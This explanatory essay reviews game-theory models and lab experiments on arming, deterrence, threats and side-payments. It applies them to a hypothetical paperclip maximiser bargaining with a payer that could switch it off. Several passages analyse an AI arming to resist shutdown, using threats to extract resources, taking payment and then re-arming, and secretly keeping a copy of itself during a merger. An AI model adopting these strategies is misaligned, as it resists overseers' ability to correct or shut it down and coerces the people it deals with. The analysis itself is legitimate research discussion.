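Settling can also preserve trade. *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2017) models two identical countries that contest a resource such as land, oil or water. Each makes a different product from it, and each needs both products to make the best use of what it has. The countries can trade if they settle but not if they fight. Both use some of the contested resource to arm, which leaves less to divide.

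If trade is valuable enough, a country does at least as well with half the resource and trade as with all of it and no trade. Neither country then wants everything, because it would have nobody left to trade with. Each country's ideal settlement leaves the other a substantial share and no longer depends on what the other could get by fighting. Arms therefore bring no advantage under the equal sacrifice rule, and neither country builds any.

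The split-the-surplus rule can also support peace without arms, but less reliably. It can do so when half the resource with trade is worth between one and two times as much as all of it without trade, though even then the countries may arm because each expects the other to. When trade is more valuable than that, they always arm under this rule, because the surplus is so large that a country with a slight military advantage can claim a bigger share without disrupting trade much.

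The Nash solution no longer matches an equal split of the surplus, because the value of the resource now depends on how the countries divide it. In this model, the Nash solution always leads to some arming.

When trade is less valuable, the countries arm under all three rules, though less than they would for a war. Suppose each starts with 100 units, and having half the resource with trade is worth about 71 per cent as much as having all of it without trade. In the model, each country then spends 50 units on arms if it expects a war, about 41 if it expects to split the surplus, about 37 under the Nash solution and about 31 under equal sacrifice. The prospect of trade discourages arming because it makes each unit of the resource more valuable, so a country gives up more by spending it on weapons.

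Humans and a paperclip maximiser could trade in this way without valuing the same things. In the model, countries exchange inputs rather than finished goods, so each side would only have to make something the other could use. For instance, the maximiser might supply refined metal in exchange for energy. If it can make everything it needs with fewer resources than humans would use, it no longer has this reason to leave them a share.

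These results apply when the two sides settle their dispute once. If they must negotiate again every year, they may also have to arm every year, whereas a decisive war could end the dispute. Skaperdas models this choice, which can reverse the result of the 100-unit example.

Suppose the 100 units come up for division each year, and the winner of a war would keep the resource for good but get only 60 units a year from it. Each side values next year's income at 60 per cent of this year's. Sixty units a year are then worth 150 today, so each side would spend 37.5 on a war and could expect to net 37.5. If they split the surplus every year instead, a war over the same prize remains possible, so each side spends 37.5 on arms every year to improve its terms. Each side then keeps 12.5 of its 50 units a year, which is worth only about 31 today, so both do better by fighting. If they valued next year's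 income at half of this year's, peace would be worth 40 to each side and war 30. Contrary to what one might expect, patience makes war more attractive here, because a patient side cares more about ending the yearly spending on arms.

*Trade Interdependence, Arming and the Choice between War and Peace* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2025) models two countries that arm repeatedly and can trade with each other. If war is sufficiently destructive, peace is stable even when the gains from trade are tiny, though the countries stay armed unless trade is valuable enough to both. If war is only moderately destructive, large gains from trade can still keep the peace. With smaller gains, only an armed peace is possible, and it lasts only if one country has considerably more resources than the other. Evenly matched countries arm the most, so they would save the most on arming by ending the dispute through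 a war.

### When one side is much stronger

Schaller and Skaperdas (2019) find in *Bargaining and Conflict with Up-Front Investments* that inequality can have the opposite effect. The inequality in their model is in how effectively the sides fight, whereas in the trade model it is in how much they own. Each side first invests in military capacity, such as equipment and organisation. If there is a war, it must also pay for the fighting. A settlement avoids this second cost, and the sides split the saving equally.

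In one version of the model, two sides contest 100 units and one fights three times as effectively as the other for the same effort. The stronger side then does better in a war:

| | Stronger side's investment | Weaker side's investment | Each side's fighting costs | Stronger side's share or chance of winning | Stronger side nets | Weaker side nets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settlement | 9.4 | 9.4 | 0 | 75% | 65.6 | 15.6 |
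| War | 8.1 | 0.9 | 9 | 90% | 72.9 | 0.1 |

If both sides expect to bargain, the weaker one invests as much as the stronger, because its capacity improves its terms and it won't lose anything to fighting. If the weaker side expects a war that it will probably lose, it invests almost nothing. The stronger side can then invest a little less than it would for a settlement and still win nine times out of ten. The war wastes about 27 units in total and the settlement about 19, but the weaker side's loss from going to war is larger than that difference, so the stronger side does better in a war than in a settlement.

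The stronger side prefers war only before the investments are made. Once each side has invested 9.4 units expecting a settlement, the stronger side would get 75 by settling and could expect only about 56 from a war. To get the higher payoff it expects from war, it must rule out negotiation in advance, so that the weaker side gives up on arming. *Problems of commitment in arming and war* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2018) also finds that the ability to make short-term commitments can cause a war, even in a dispute that will not recur. A deal before anyone invests could leave both sides better off, and *Preemptive Offers versus Counter Offers with Investments in Fallback Positions* (Aköz, Anbarcı and Rong, 2018) finds that an early offer can prevent this kind of waste.

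The evidence that unequal power leads to war is mixed. Schaller and Skaperdas point out that in every war the United States has fought since it invaded Grenada in 1983, its opponent was far weaker. They don't claim that their model explains those wars, and a government may avoid opponents it might lose to. They also review three laboratory experiments on unequal power. In one, greater inequality did not increase conflict. In another, it increased conflict less than theory predicted, and in the third, it increased conflict only when the participants bargained over the division themselves. None of the experiments tested the effect of investing in advance.

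Whether the stronger side commits to war or leaves negotiation open also depends on who makes the final offer. If the weaker side can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it keeps the whole saving from avoiding a war, and the stronger side will almost always prefer to commit to war. If the stronger side makes the offer, it keeps the saving and prefers war only when its advantage is extreme. A payer that could easily switch the recipient off can therefore insist on making the final offer with little risk that this will provoke a war. Insisting on it against a much stronger recipient does risk provoking one, because a recipient that expects only the bare minimum from a settlement has little reason to leave negotiation open.

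## Arms that deter an attack

In most of the examples so far, two sides arm and then settle, so their weapons change the terms and are otherwise wasted. But those examples assume the sides can enforce a settlement. If nothing stops either side from attacking, weapons may keep the peace. For instance, the fortifications that let the recipient demand more also make the payer less likely to attack.

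### Doves, hawks and deterrents

*Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars* (Jackson and Morelli, 2007) models two countries that cannot make binding agreements. Each year, each country chooses how much to spend on arms, sees what the other has chosen, and decides whether to attack. If neither attacks, both start the next year with no arms. A war ends the game. Both countries pay the cost of fighting, and the winner permanently takes part of the loser's income.

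In one of their examples, rescaled here, each country has an income of 100 units a year. The winner of a war gains half the loser's income, and the other half is lost. A country's chance of winning equals its share of the arms. Each country values next year's income at half of this year's, so a payment of 50 every year, starting next year, is worth 50 today.

If a war would cost each country more than 50, they can live in peace without arms. Even a country that was sure to win would gain only 50 by attacking.

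If a war would cost less than 12.5, the countries can end up certain to fight. Each spends 37.5 on arms because it expects the other to. Once that money is spent, war gives each country an even chance of winning 150 a year, which is worth 75 minus the cost of fighting. Peace would leave each with only 62.5 a year, because it would have to keep spending 37.5 a year on arms. Both countries therefore prefer to fight, partly to escape the yearly cost of arms.

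Between these limits, no fixed level of arms is stable. Suppose a war would cost 30. If both countries spend 37.5, war is worth 45 and peace 62.5, so both prefer peace. But either could then save money by spending a little less, without provoking an attack. If neither arms, peace is worth 100, but a country that built a token force and attacked could expect 120. In every equilibrium, each country varies its arms unpredictably. There is then some chance of war every year, so peace can last a long time but eventually ends.

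Governments don't set their military budgets at random. Jackson and Morelli suggest that a country's choice may only look random to a rival that cannot see how it was made. Alternatively, there may be many countries, each with a steady level of arms, and none knows which of the others it will face.

In these equilibria, a player's level of arms puts it in one of three roles. "Doves" arm lightly, never attack, and are sometimes attacked. "Hawks" arm heavily, attack doves, and are never attacked. "Deterrents" arm enough to discourage some hawks from attacking, although arming that much would not be worthwhile against weaker opponents.

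There must be deterrents as well as hawks and doves. Suppose countries chose only low or high arms. Switching from low to high arms against a dove turns peace into a war the country will probably win. If this is worthwhile, switching against a hawk is even more worthwhile, because it turns a war the country would probably lose into peace and saves the cost of fighting. High arms would then be the better choice against every opponent, and nobody would remain a dove. Deterrents prevent this by leaving hawks with fewer opponents they can profitably attack.

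More effective weapons can therefore make war less frequent. In a version of the model with just three levels of arms, when a hawk becomes more likely to beat a dove, more countries choose the deterrent level and fewer choose either of the others. Countries may also spend more on arms, so they are not necessarily better off.

Jackson and Morelli also consider what happens if a dove can sometimes pay a hawk to call off its attack for the year. The countries arm before they know whether a deal will be possible. The hawk receives only enough to make up for not fighting, so only the dove gains from the deal, by avoiding a war. As deals become more likely, there are more hawks and fewer deterrents, while the number of doves stays the same. Low arms would become the best choice for everyone if hawks did not also become more common.

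War becomes less frequent overall but more likely when a deal is impossible, and the countries are on average no better off. Once deals are likely enough, no country chooses the level of arms that deters an attack, because paying off hawks is cheaper than deterring them. Nearly all countries arm lightly and end up better off only when a deal is almost certain. A payer that can usually buy peace may therefore neglect the defences it will need when no deal is possible.

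Records of wars and military disputes from 1816 to 2000 fit this pattern to some extent. Over that period, disputes per country became more frequent, wars per country became somewhat less frequent, and the share of the population in the military varied more between countries. But the data are noisy, the number of countries and the technology of war changed greatly, and negotiated settlements actually became less common. Jackson and Morelli present the trends only as a reason for further research.

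Their result also depends on timing. They contrast it with an earlier model by the political scientist Robert Powell, in which countries take turns adjusting their arms. Each country must choose a level that will still be safe after its rival responds, which leads to a permanent armed peace. War becomes a risk when a country can change its forces before its rival can react.

### How far two sides can disarm

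Fearon's *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018) combines deterrence with bargaining in a model where two states repeatedly choose how much to arm and whether to attack. Their arms protect them, can be used to take territory, and influence how they resolve other disputes. Both states could save money by arming less, but a state that cuts its arms below a limit, which Fearon calls the war constraint, gives the other a reason to attack.

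Such a limit can arise in a variation on the 100-unit dispute. Suppose a war would leave 80 units, and the two sides agree to split the resource equally, however much each has armed. If each has 5 units of arms, each nets 45. A side that breaks the agreement does best to build 15 units instead of 5 and attack before the other can respond. It then has a three in four chance of winning 80, which is worth 60. Subtracting its 15 units of arms leaves 45, so neither side gains by attacking. If both had only 4 units of arms, each would net 46 from peace, but an attacker could expect to net about 48.

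| Units left after a war | Each side's arms if they compete for better terms | Least each side needs to be safe from attack |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 15 | 0.5 |
| 80 | 20 | 5 |
| 90 | 22.5 | 10 |

In the middle column, the two sides are assumed to settle by splitting the surplus equally. When a war would leave 80 units, each side then spends 20 on arms, though 5 would be enough for safety. The remaining 15 only cancel out the other side's efforts to get better terms. An agreement to stay at 5 would save each side those 15 units, but something would have to stop them from arming to reopen the terms. If they deal with each other every year, the prospect of a return to full competition might be enough.

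Deterring a less destructive war takes more arms, because an attacker has more to win. In Fearon's model, when two states choose their arms simultaneously and also compete over other issues, one tends to arm more if the other comes to value territory more. An agent that wants all matter for paperclips would give its neighbours a strong reason of this kind to arm, even if it had no weapons yet.

Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, extends Fearon's model and finds that, under some conditions, the states do worst when attackers have a moderate advantage over defenders, and a larger advantage leaves the states better off. Making attack easier relative to defense therefore does not always increase the danger.

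### When peace takes more arms than war

In a crisis, mobilising troops improves a state's chances in a war and may also show that it is willing to fight. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev, 2005) models both effects. A defender holds some territory and decides how much to spend on protecting it. A challenger sees this and either gives up or mobilises its own forces. If the challenger mobilises, the defender can surrender the territory or resist. If the defender resists, the challenger must attack or back down. The defender does not know how much the challenger values the territory.

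Suppose the territory is worth 60 to the defender and anything from 0 to 100 to the challenger, with every value equally likely. A war would cost the defender 20.

If a war would cost the challenger 35, the defender spends only 7. A challenger that values the territory at 33 or more mobilises 33, and the defender surrenders. There is no war, but the defender has a 67 per cent chance of losing the territory.

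If a war would cost the challenger only 1, the defender spends 25. A challenger that values the territory at less than 36 gives up. One that values it at 55 or more mobilises 50, which is enough to make the defender surrender. A challenger in between could also get the territory peacefully by mobilising 50, but it prefers to spend less and fight. War breaks out only in this middle range, and the chance of it is 19 per cent.

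Deterrence can be expensive for the defender too. If the defender knew that this challenger valued the territory at 50, it would spend about 37 on arms and the challenger would give up. Before spending anything, the defender would have preferred surrendering the territory to fighting for it. But it can't recover the 37, so surrendering would now leave it at −37, while fighting would leave it at about −5 or better. The spending therefore makes its threat to resist believable. When the defender has to guess the challenger's valuation, it spends only 25, and the same challenger fights.

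A paperclip maximiser that faces shutdown doesn't need to spend money to show that it would resist. Surrender would leave it with nothing, so it loses nothing by using whatever defences it has. But it does have to make those defences strong enough that the payer would rather leave it alone.

### Rockets in a laboratory

Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019), in *Arms Races and Conflict*, tested deterrence in a game where attacking brought no profit. They paired 228 students at Monash University for 13 rounds. In each of the first 12 rounds, a player earned between AU$1.70 and AU$3.40 from a lottery and could buy one "rocket" for AU$1. In any round, a player could also pay AU$1.50 to strike the other. If the attacker had more rockets, the victim lost all their past lottery earnings and 90 per cent of their future ones. If both had the same number, both suffered this loss. Players who struck with fewer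 rockets harmed only themselves.

Players who cared only about money, and knew that their partners did too, would never strike or buy rockets. But in the basic version, one player struck in 13 of the 29 pairs, and the attacker always had more rockets. In 17 pairs, one player got ahead, and in nine of those the leader struck immediately. In the other 12 pairs, both players bought a rocket in every round, spending AU$12 each, and nobody struck.

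In a second version, one player started with half a rocket, so the two could never be equally armed. Players struck in 21 of 30 pairs, although they spent only AU$2.43 each on rockets, compared with AU$7.22 in the basic version. A small lead was especially dangerous. Fifteen of the 21 strikes came when the players were half a rocket apart, while seven of the nine peaceful pairs kept a gap of at least one and a half rockets.

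A large gap may be safer because the weaker player cannot quickly catch up, which gives the stronger one less to fear. Unequal strength can also make peace easier to keep in the theoretical model of *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2010), when each side is unsure what the other will do. Under that uncertainty, more weapons may make peace either easier or harder to keep, whereas they always strengthen deterrence when each side can be sure what the other will do.

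Trade also made peace more likely. Abbink and colleagues kept the half-rocket advantage but let each pair bargain over an extra AU$7 in every round. A strike ended this bargaining for good. Strikes occurred in only 7 of 26 pairs, though players spent about as much on rockets as without trade. In the pairs that stayed peaceful, nearly 90 per cent of the bargains were equal splits and rockets had almost no effect on a player's share, perhaps because a strike would have cost the attacker money and so made a poor threat.

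Most players seem to have armed out of fear. When asked why they had bought rockets, 82 per cent of buyers in the basic version and in another version that hid the players' stocks said they wanted protection, and fewer than 5 per cent said they wanted to strike. But a player who buys a rocket for protection also gains the ability to strike a partner who doesn't buy one, and the partner cannot see why the player bought it.

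### When weapons make fighting costlier

In another experiment, reported in *The Costs of Conflict*, Smith, Houser and colleagues made fighting profitable. They had 108 students at George Mason University compete in pairs for a resource worth 100 experimental dollars a round. Each player bought up to five units of arms at 10 dollars each, saw what the other had bought, and chose whether to cooperate or fight. If both cooperated, they divided the resource in proportion to their arms but had to pay for those arms again every round. If either chose to fight, one player won the whole resource for all remaining rounds, and neither had to pay for arms again. Each player's chance of winning equalled their share of the arms.

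Players chose to fight 72.4 per cent of the time when a fight always destroyed 10 dollars' worth of the resource per round. When it instead destroyed 10 dollars' worth for each unit of arms the two players had bought, they chose to fight 37.5 per cent of the time.

This comparison does not show that the link between arms and destruction made fights rare. Players in the second version bought about three units each, so a typical fight would have destroyed around 60 per cent of the resource instead of 10 per cent. They might have fought just as rarely if every fight had destroyed 60 per cent, regardless of how many arms they had.

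In the version where destruction was fixed, players with more arms were more likely to fight, though the evidence for this was fairly weak. More arms raised the cost of peace in this version but did not make war more destructive. In the version where destruction grew with arms, heavily armed players were no more likely to fight than lightly armed ones. Smith and colleagues had predicted this because they expected the extra destruction to cancel out the extra cost of an armed peace.

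Making arms more expensive did not prevent fights either. When the price rose from 10 to 30 dollars a unit, players bought fewer arms in both versions. But in the version where destruction grew with arms, they chose to fight 55 per cent of the time, up from 37.5 per cent. Cheaper arms had made war more destructive and peace less expensive to maintain. Part of the increase may have come from the experimenters rounding losses up to zero, which made fighting less risky for players who had bought expensive arms.

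### Arming when no payment is on offer

A payer that could switch off an unarmed paperclip maximiser at no cost gives it a reason to arm without offering anything.

Suppose the maximiser holds metal and energy worth 10 units to each side, and the payer is certain to win a fight. As in the earlier one-sided example, defences that would do D units of damage to an attacker take D²/80 units to build. With no defences, the maximiser loses everything. If it uses 1.25 units to build defences that would do 10 units of damage, the payer would gain nothing by attacking, and the maximiser keeps the other 8.75. It will build these defences even if it knows that the payer never pays anyone.

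The table compares a payer that never pays with one that splits the surplus equally whenever an attack would still be profitable. It assumes that the payer does not attack if it would only break even.

| Value of what the maximiser holds | Damage capacity it builds if the payer never pays | Damage capacity it builds if the payer splits the surplus |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 |
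| 76 | 76 | 20 |
| 100 | 0 | 20 |

At 10 or 50 units, the offer makes no difference, because the maximiser gains more by fully protecting itself than by collecting half the surplus. At 76 units, full protection is barely worthwhile and a payment would leave the maximiser with more, so the offer reduces arming. At 100 units, full protection would take 125, more than it would protect, so the maximiser arms only if it expects payment, as the LessWrong sceptic feared.

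These figures assume that the defences can't be used to attack and that the payer builds nothing in response. An army would also protect the maximiser, but it would threaten the payer, which would then have a reason to arm.

The maximiser needs fewer defences if the payer would lose something by attacking even an undefended maximiser, for instance because the two trade with each other. If the maximiser holds 10 units and the payer would already lose 4 by attacking, 6 units of damage capacity are enough, and they cost only 0.45. If the payer would already lose 10, the maximiser doesn't need any.

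## Agreeing before anyone arms

In most of the examples so far, the two sides arm first and talk afterwards. The LessWrong advocate's reply to the sceptic in effect reverses that order, so that the two sides agree before arming, on terms that take into account the arms race they avoid.

### Threats that nobody carries out

Game theorists have a standard model in which threats affect a settlement without anyone carrying them out. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, let the players choose their own disagreement point. Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, describe the model as a game in two stages. First, each player independently chooses a threat, which is what it will do if there is no deal, and the two threats together fix the disagreement point. The players then receive the Nash bargaining solution for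 that point. Each player therefore chooses its threat only for its effect on the settlement.

If both sides value a resource R in proportion to how much of it they get, they split the surplus equally. When the threats would leave the payer with d1 and the recipient with d2, the recipient's share of the settlement is

d2 + (R − d1 − d2)/2 = (R + d2 − d1)/2

Only the difference between d1 and d2 matters, so a threat improves a player's terms if it would hurt the other side more than the side making it. The players have exactly opposite interests in this difference, and Nash showed that all equilibria of the game give the same settlement. With more than two players, there may be several possible settlements, as *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) points out.

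The advocate's own example was a button that could destroy half of everything the payer values. Suppose the payer holds 100 units. Without the button, the payer could switch the recipient off at no cost, and the recipient would get nothing. With the button, a breakdown in talks would leave the payer with 50 units and the recipient with none, so an agreement would save 50 units. Splitting those equally gives the recipient 25 units without it ever pressing the button, and leaves the payer with 75.

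A threat can be valuable even if carrying it out would hurt the player who makes it. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice and Bob have $10,000 each, and Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money and cost her $500. She demands $1,000. In Nash's model she could get $4,750, which is half the difference between Bob's loss and hers.

But if Bob refuses, pressing the button costs Alice $500 and brings her nothing. Players in Nash's model cannot back down, because they are committed to their threats. Mao (1993), in *Commitments to Threat Strategies in Nash Bargaining*, objects that players are in principle free to decide whether to commit themselves. Houba and Bolt (1997), in *Strategic bargaining in the variable threat game*, modelled the talks as alternating offers, with and without commitment. Their results differed from those of the standard models unless they added further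 assumptions.

Threats are easier to believe if players can act on them while they negotiate. In Abreu and Pearce's model, two players affect each other's income in every period until they sign an enforceable contract. Each player has a small chance of being stubborn and following a fixed strategy whatever happens, so a rational player can gain by pretending to be stubborn. A player who demands the share Nash's model predicts, and carries out the corresponding threat until the other gives in, gets almost exactly that share. The threat works because the opponent loses more by waiting. Their later paper, *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, argues that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in this repeated setting than in Nash's original one. The model would fit a blockade well but not the advocate's button, because a single press does all its damage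 at once and leaves nothing to threaten with afterwards.

### The price of weapons nobody has built

The earlier one-sided example can show what weapons are worth to a recipient that could build them but hasn't. If the two sides bargain only after the recipient arms, the recipient ends up with 5 of the original 100 units and the payer with 90.

Suppose the payer and the recipient can talk before the recipient builds any weapons. If these talks fail, the recipient will arm and the two will settle later, so the disagreement point is 5 for the recipient and 90 for the payer. The weapons use up the other 5 of the 100 units. An early deal saves those 5 units, and splitting them equally gives the recipient 7.5 and the payer 92.5.

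Both sides gain 2.5 units, and the recipient builds no weapons, as the advocate said. Early bargaining therefore avoids the waste of arming. But the payer still gives 7.5 units to an unarmed agent, because that agent could arm. The payer would give nothing to an agent that could never build weapons.

This gives the recipient a reason to improve its ability to arm before the first talks. If its weapons cost half as much, it could expect a net gain of 10 units from arming, while the payer would keep 80. An early deal would then give the recipient 15 and the payer 85. The recipient would therefore spend up to 7.5 units on research or factories that halved the cost of weapons, even if it never meant to build any. The two sides could avoid this spending too by bargaining before the research, but the deal would then have to compensate the recipient for its ability to do research. Some of the spending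 might be useful anyway, since a factory that can make weapons can probably make paperclips.

The figure of 7.5 assumes that the recipient would have time to arm if the early talks failed. But in this example an unarmed recipient can do no damage, so the payer would gain by attacking at once. If the attack had an even chance of succeeding before the recipient spent anything, the disagreement point would be 95 for the payer and 2.5 for the recipient, and an early deal would give them 96.25 and 3.75. If the attack were sure to succeed, the recipient would get nothing. The advocate's reply therefore works best for a recipient that is unarmed but already hard to attack.

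The figure also assumes that the recipient can threaten only what it would really do. If early talks failed, it would do best to build 20 units of damage capacity. In Nash's model, it could commit to building more than that.

| Damage capacity the recipient will build if early talks fail | Cost of building it | If it builds: recipient nets, payer keeps | Early deal: recipient gets, payer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
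| 20 | 5 | 5, 90 | 7.5, 92.5 |
| 30 | 11.25 | 3.75, 85 | 9.4, 90.6 |
| 40 | 20 | 0, 80 | 10, 90 |
| 50 | 31.25 | −6.25, 75 | 9.4, 90.6 |

A recipient that commits to building 40 units gets 10 from an early deal and leaves the payer 90. The payer would have kept the same 90 if the recipient had armed in the usual way, so the recipient takes the whole benefit of talking early. It can make a larger threat because an early deal in effect makes the payer bear half the cost of weapons that nobody builds. But without some way to bind itself, the recipient would abandon the threat if talks failed, since building 40 units would leave it with nothing and building 20 would leave it with 5.

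When both sides can arm, early bargaining may involve no payment. In the earlier example of two evenly matched sides, each spent 15 units on arms, received 50 and netted 35. If they settle before arming, each gets 50.

Unequal sides also gain from an early deal, but the terms depend heavily on what they expect to happen if talks fail. In the earlier case where one side fought three times as effectively as the other, a settlement after both had invested left the stronger side with 65.6 units and the weaker with 15.6. Splitting the saving from an early deal equally would give them 75 and 25. But if the stronger side could rule out any later negotiation, failure would mean war, worth 72.9 to the stronger side and 0.1 to the weaker. An early deal would then give them about 86 and 14.

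### Taking the payment and asking again

Suppose the recipient turns its 7.5 units into paperclips and remains free to arm. It now faces the same choice as before. It can spend 5 units on weapons and collect another 10, which brings its total to 12.5 and leaves the payer with 82.5. Arming still wastes 5 units, and the payer is worse off than if it had waited for the recipient to arm and paid only once.

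A payer that expects this will refuse to pay early. The recipient then arms, and the payer ends with 90 units and the recipient with 5, although both would have preferred 92.5 and 7.5. This is a *commitment problem*, in which a deal that both sides prefer falls through because one side would later gain by breaking it. The advocate's reply therefore needs a binding agreement that prevents the recipient from taking the 7.5 units, then arming and asking again.

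The payer may also be tempted to break the deal. If the recipient stores its 7.5 units as metal, the payer could switch it off without losing anything and take the metal back. The recipient could prevent this by building 7.5 units of damage capacity, which would take only about 0.7 units of metal. But it would then have some of the weapons the payer was paying it not to build.

One LessWrong participant made a similar point in economic terms, arguing that a deal requires commitments each party can verify, as well as communication. In a market economy, the enforcement of property rights makes such commitments possible. Where enforcement is weak, each party has to assume that the other will exploit the gap, so they settle for a less efficient deal. The advocate agreed, but held that sufficiently rational agents should be able to commit themselves in advance. This reply assumes the problem is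 already solved, because two very capable agents might still have no way to make commitments that the other could trust.

The advocate also suggested replacing war with a less wasteful test of strength. The two agents could fight over 1 per cent of the universe, or simulate a war, after committing themselves to accept the result. If waste grows in proportion to what is at stake, a war over 1 per cent would avoid 99 per cent of it. Such a test could settle a disagreement about who would win, but the loser would still have nearly all its forces and could break its commitment by starting the real war.

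### Merging into one agent

The merger proposal in *Self-modification as a game theory problem* is meant to solve the commitment problem by leaving nobody to break the deal, since both agents shut down once their joint successor has all their resources. Its advocate claimed that neither agent would have to prove it was rational, because they could design the process so that any deviation helped the other side. The comments don't explain how, but the gradual transfer of resources may make this possible.

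Suppose two sides have 20 units of arms each and have agreed to share 100 units of resources equally. A war would destroy 20 of the 100, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the arms. If one side scrapped 12 units of arms before the other scrapped any, the second side could attack with 20 units against 8. It would have a 71 per cent chance of winning the remaining 80 units of resources, worth about 57 on average, which is more than the 50 it would get by keeping the agreement.

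In a merger, the 12 units go to the successor. If the successor defends whichever side has kept its word, the attacker faces 20 units instead of 8. Its even chance of winning 80 is worth only 40, so it does better to continue the transfer. Cheating becomes less attractive as the transfer goes on. Once each side has handed over 16 units, a side that deserts has 4 units against 36, and its attack is worth only 8.

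All this depends on the successor being loyal to the agreement from the start. An agent that could hide a flaw in the design might end up with everything, so designing and building the successor are probably the most dangerous stages. Building it together does have an advantage because, as a LessWrong commenter pointed out, an agent that builds another inside a test environment sees in detail how it works. But even seeing all the code may not let either side predict everything the successor will do.

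If both agents hand over all their resources before the shutdown, one that breaks the agreement by staying on has little to cheat with. The more serious danger is that an agent has secretly kept something back, such as a copy of itself or a weapon.

Another commenter objected that two sets of goals cannot be combined. The advocate's weighted sum does combine them, but it would not produce the split in the one-sided example. Suppose the successor gives the payer's goals a weight of 92.5 and paperclips a weight of 7.5, and each side values resources in proportion to their amount. Each unit spent on the payer's goals then adds 92.5 to the sum, while a unit spent on paperclips adds 7.5, so the successor makes no paperclips. A recipient that understood this would refuse the merger. It could ask instead for a successor that divides the resources 92.5 to 7.5, or for a lottery with a 7.5 per cent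 chance of turning everything into paperclips. A weighted sum can give both sides a share if the payer's goals have diminishing returns, because the successor will switch to paperclips once another unit spent on the payer's goals adds less than 7.5.

Proposals to hand power to a third party predate this exchange. A participant recalled that Herman Kahn's *On Thermonuclear War* discusses giving all nuclear weapons to the United Nations. Under that plan, the superpowers would have kept their governments, their factories and their knowledge of how to build more weapons, whereas the LessWrong merger is meant to leave neither side with the means to rearm.

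### Shares according to power

In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) considers how groups with different values might divide the future instead of competing for all of it. In one example, deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, and animal welfarists want to reduce the suffering in them. Each group values total control at 100 and losing at 0, and has an even chance of winning, so competing is worth 50 to each. If the welfarists remove 60 per cent of the suffering animals but spare the ones the ecologists care about most, each group might get an outcome worth 60.

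Tomasik argues that each side's share in a compromise will depend on its chance of winning if it kept fighting, which depends partly on its present resources and partly on how much it could grow. Tomasik thinks the movement concerned about wild animal suffering is small but has room to grow, and so would not accept an early compromise that gave it too little. This is close to the LessWrong advocate's idea of counting weapons the recipient has not built. But early deals can be hard to reach, because the growing side wants payment for strength it expects to have, and the other side may not believe the forecast. Tomasik compares this to selling a start-up company. Groupon turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010, and by 2012 the stock market valued it at less than that.

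A weaker side can still gain a lot from a compromise. In another version of the example, the welfarists have a 20 per cent chance of winning and the ecologists 80 per cent. Given the trade-off Tomasik assumes between their goals, the Nash bargaining solution gives the welfarists about 34 and the ecologists about 88. The welfarists gain 14 over what they could expect from competing, and the ecologists gain 8.

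Those gains come from differences in what each side values most. A paperclip maximiser and a rival that wants only staples have no such differences if they need the same materials. A paperclip maximiser with twice its rival's power might get two thirds of the resources from a deal, but if neither side minds risk and competing wastes nothing, a two in three chance of getting everything would be just as good. In the one-sided example, an early deal is worth making only because it saves the 5 units that would otherwise go into weapons.

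An agent can gain bargaining strength by being useful to the other side as well as by being dangerous. Tomasik imagines a staple design with room for paperclips inside. The staple maximiser wouldn't normally add them, but it could offer to do so in exchange for more than a third of the resources. The other side would gain from this too.

Tomasik sees no way around weighting compromises by power, though the earlier comparison of division rules suggests that norms can at least reduce that weight. Tomasik also recognises that agents need reliable ways to make and keep compromises, and that this is especially hard if one side ends up in control with no opposition left. If agents agreed to divide the universe before anyone spread through it, the deal would have to last for billions of years, so the agents carrying it out would have to keep their goals for that long. A merged successor has the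 same weakness, because neither original agent would be there to object if its goals drifted.

### An experiment with payments before the fight

Companies sometimes pay potential rivals to avoid a costly competition before it begins. For instance, a company that holds a drug patent may pay another company to delay its generic version. These deals benefit both companies, but the US Federal Trade Commission has estimated that they delay generic drugs by an average of 17 months and cost consumers about $3.5 billion a year.

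In *Side-Payments and the Costs of Conflict* (2013), Kimbrough and Sheremeta tested payments of this kind with 104 students at a private American university. Pairs competed for a prize of 60 tokens. In a fight, each player's chance of winning equalled their share of the total spending. In theory, each player therefore spends 15 tokens, a quarter of the prize, and comes out 15 tokens ahead on average.

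In some sessions, one player could first offer the other a payment to stay out of the fight. If the offer was binding, a recipient who accepted it gave up any claim to the prize. Since the offer was take-it-or-leave-it, theory predicts that the payer offers 15 and the recipient accepts, leaving the payer with 45. If the offer was non-binding, the recipient could take the money and fight anyway. A selfish recipient would always do so, and a payer who expected this would offer nothing.

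Each session lasted 30 rounds. The students changed partners at random after every round, and those who could make or receive offers switched roles halfway through.

| | No payments | Binding payments | Non-binding payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted offer | – | 15 | 0 |
| Average offer | – | 26.2 | 11.0 |
| Fights avoided | – | 67.5% | 14.4% |
| Average spending per player in a fight | 29.3 | 26.5 | 24.0 |
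| Predicted joint earnings | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| Actual joint earnings | 1.4 | 42.8 | 18.7 |
| Share of the gain from avoided fights | – | 87% | 39% |
| Share of the gain from lower spending | – | 13% | 61% |

Without payments, the players spent almost twice as much as predicted and wasted nearly the whole prize. Binding payments prevented most of this waste, though recipients rejected 32.5 per cent of the offers. They accepted only 17 per cent of offers below 20 tokens, but 69 per cent of those between 20 and 40 and all of those above 40. The rejected offers averaged 23.3 tokens, well above the 15 that theory predicted a fight would be worth, and players who fought in these sessions earned only about 3.5 on average. Kimbrough and Sheremeta suggest that some recipients enjoyed winning for its own sake or resented an unequal offer from someone who had become the payer by chance.

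A paperclip maximiser would not reject a good offer out of resentment, so binding payments should work better with it than they did with students, and the payer could probably offer less. Non-binding payments should work much worse than they did with students. They helped in the experiment because some recipients kept the peace without having to, and because even the pairs that fought spent less on fighting. Players who made non-binding offers earned 4.7 on average, compared with 0.7 when no payments were possible. Those who received the offers earned 14. Even when offered 40 to 60 tokens, recipients took the money and fought more than half the time. A paperclip maximiser would do so every time, unless it expected to need the payer's trust again.

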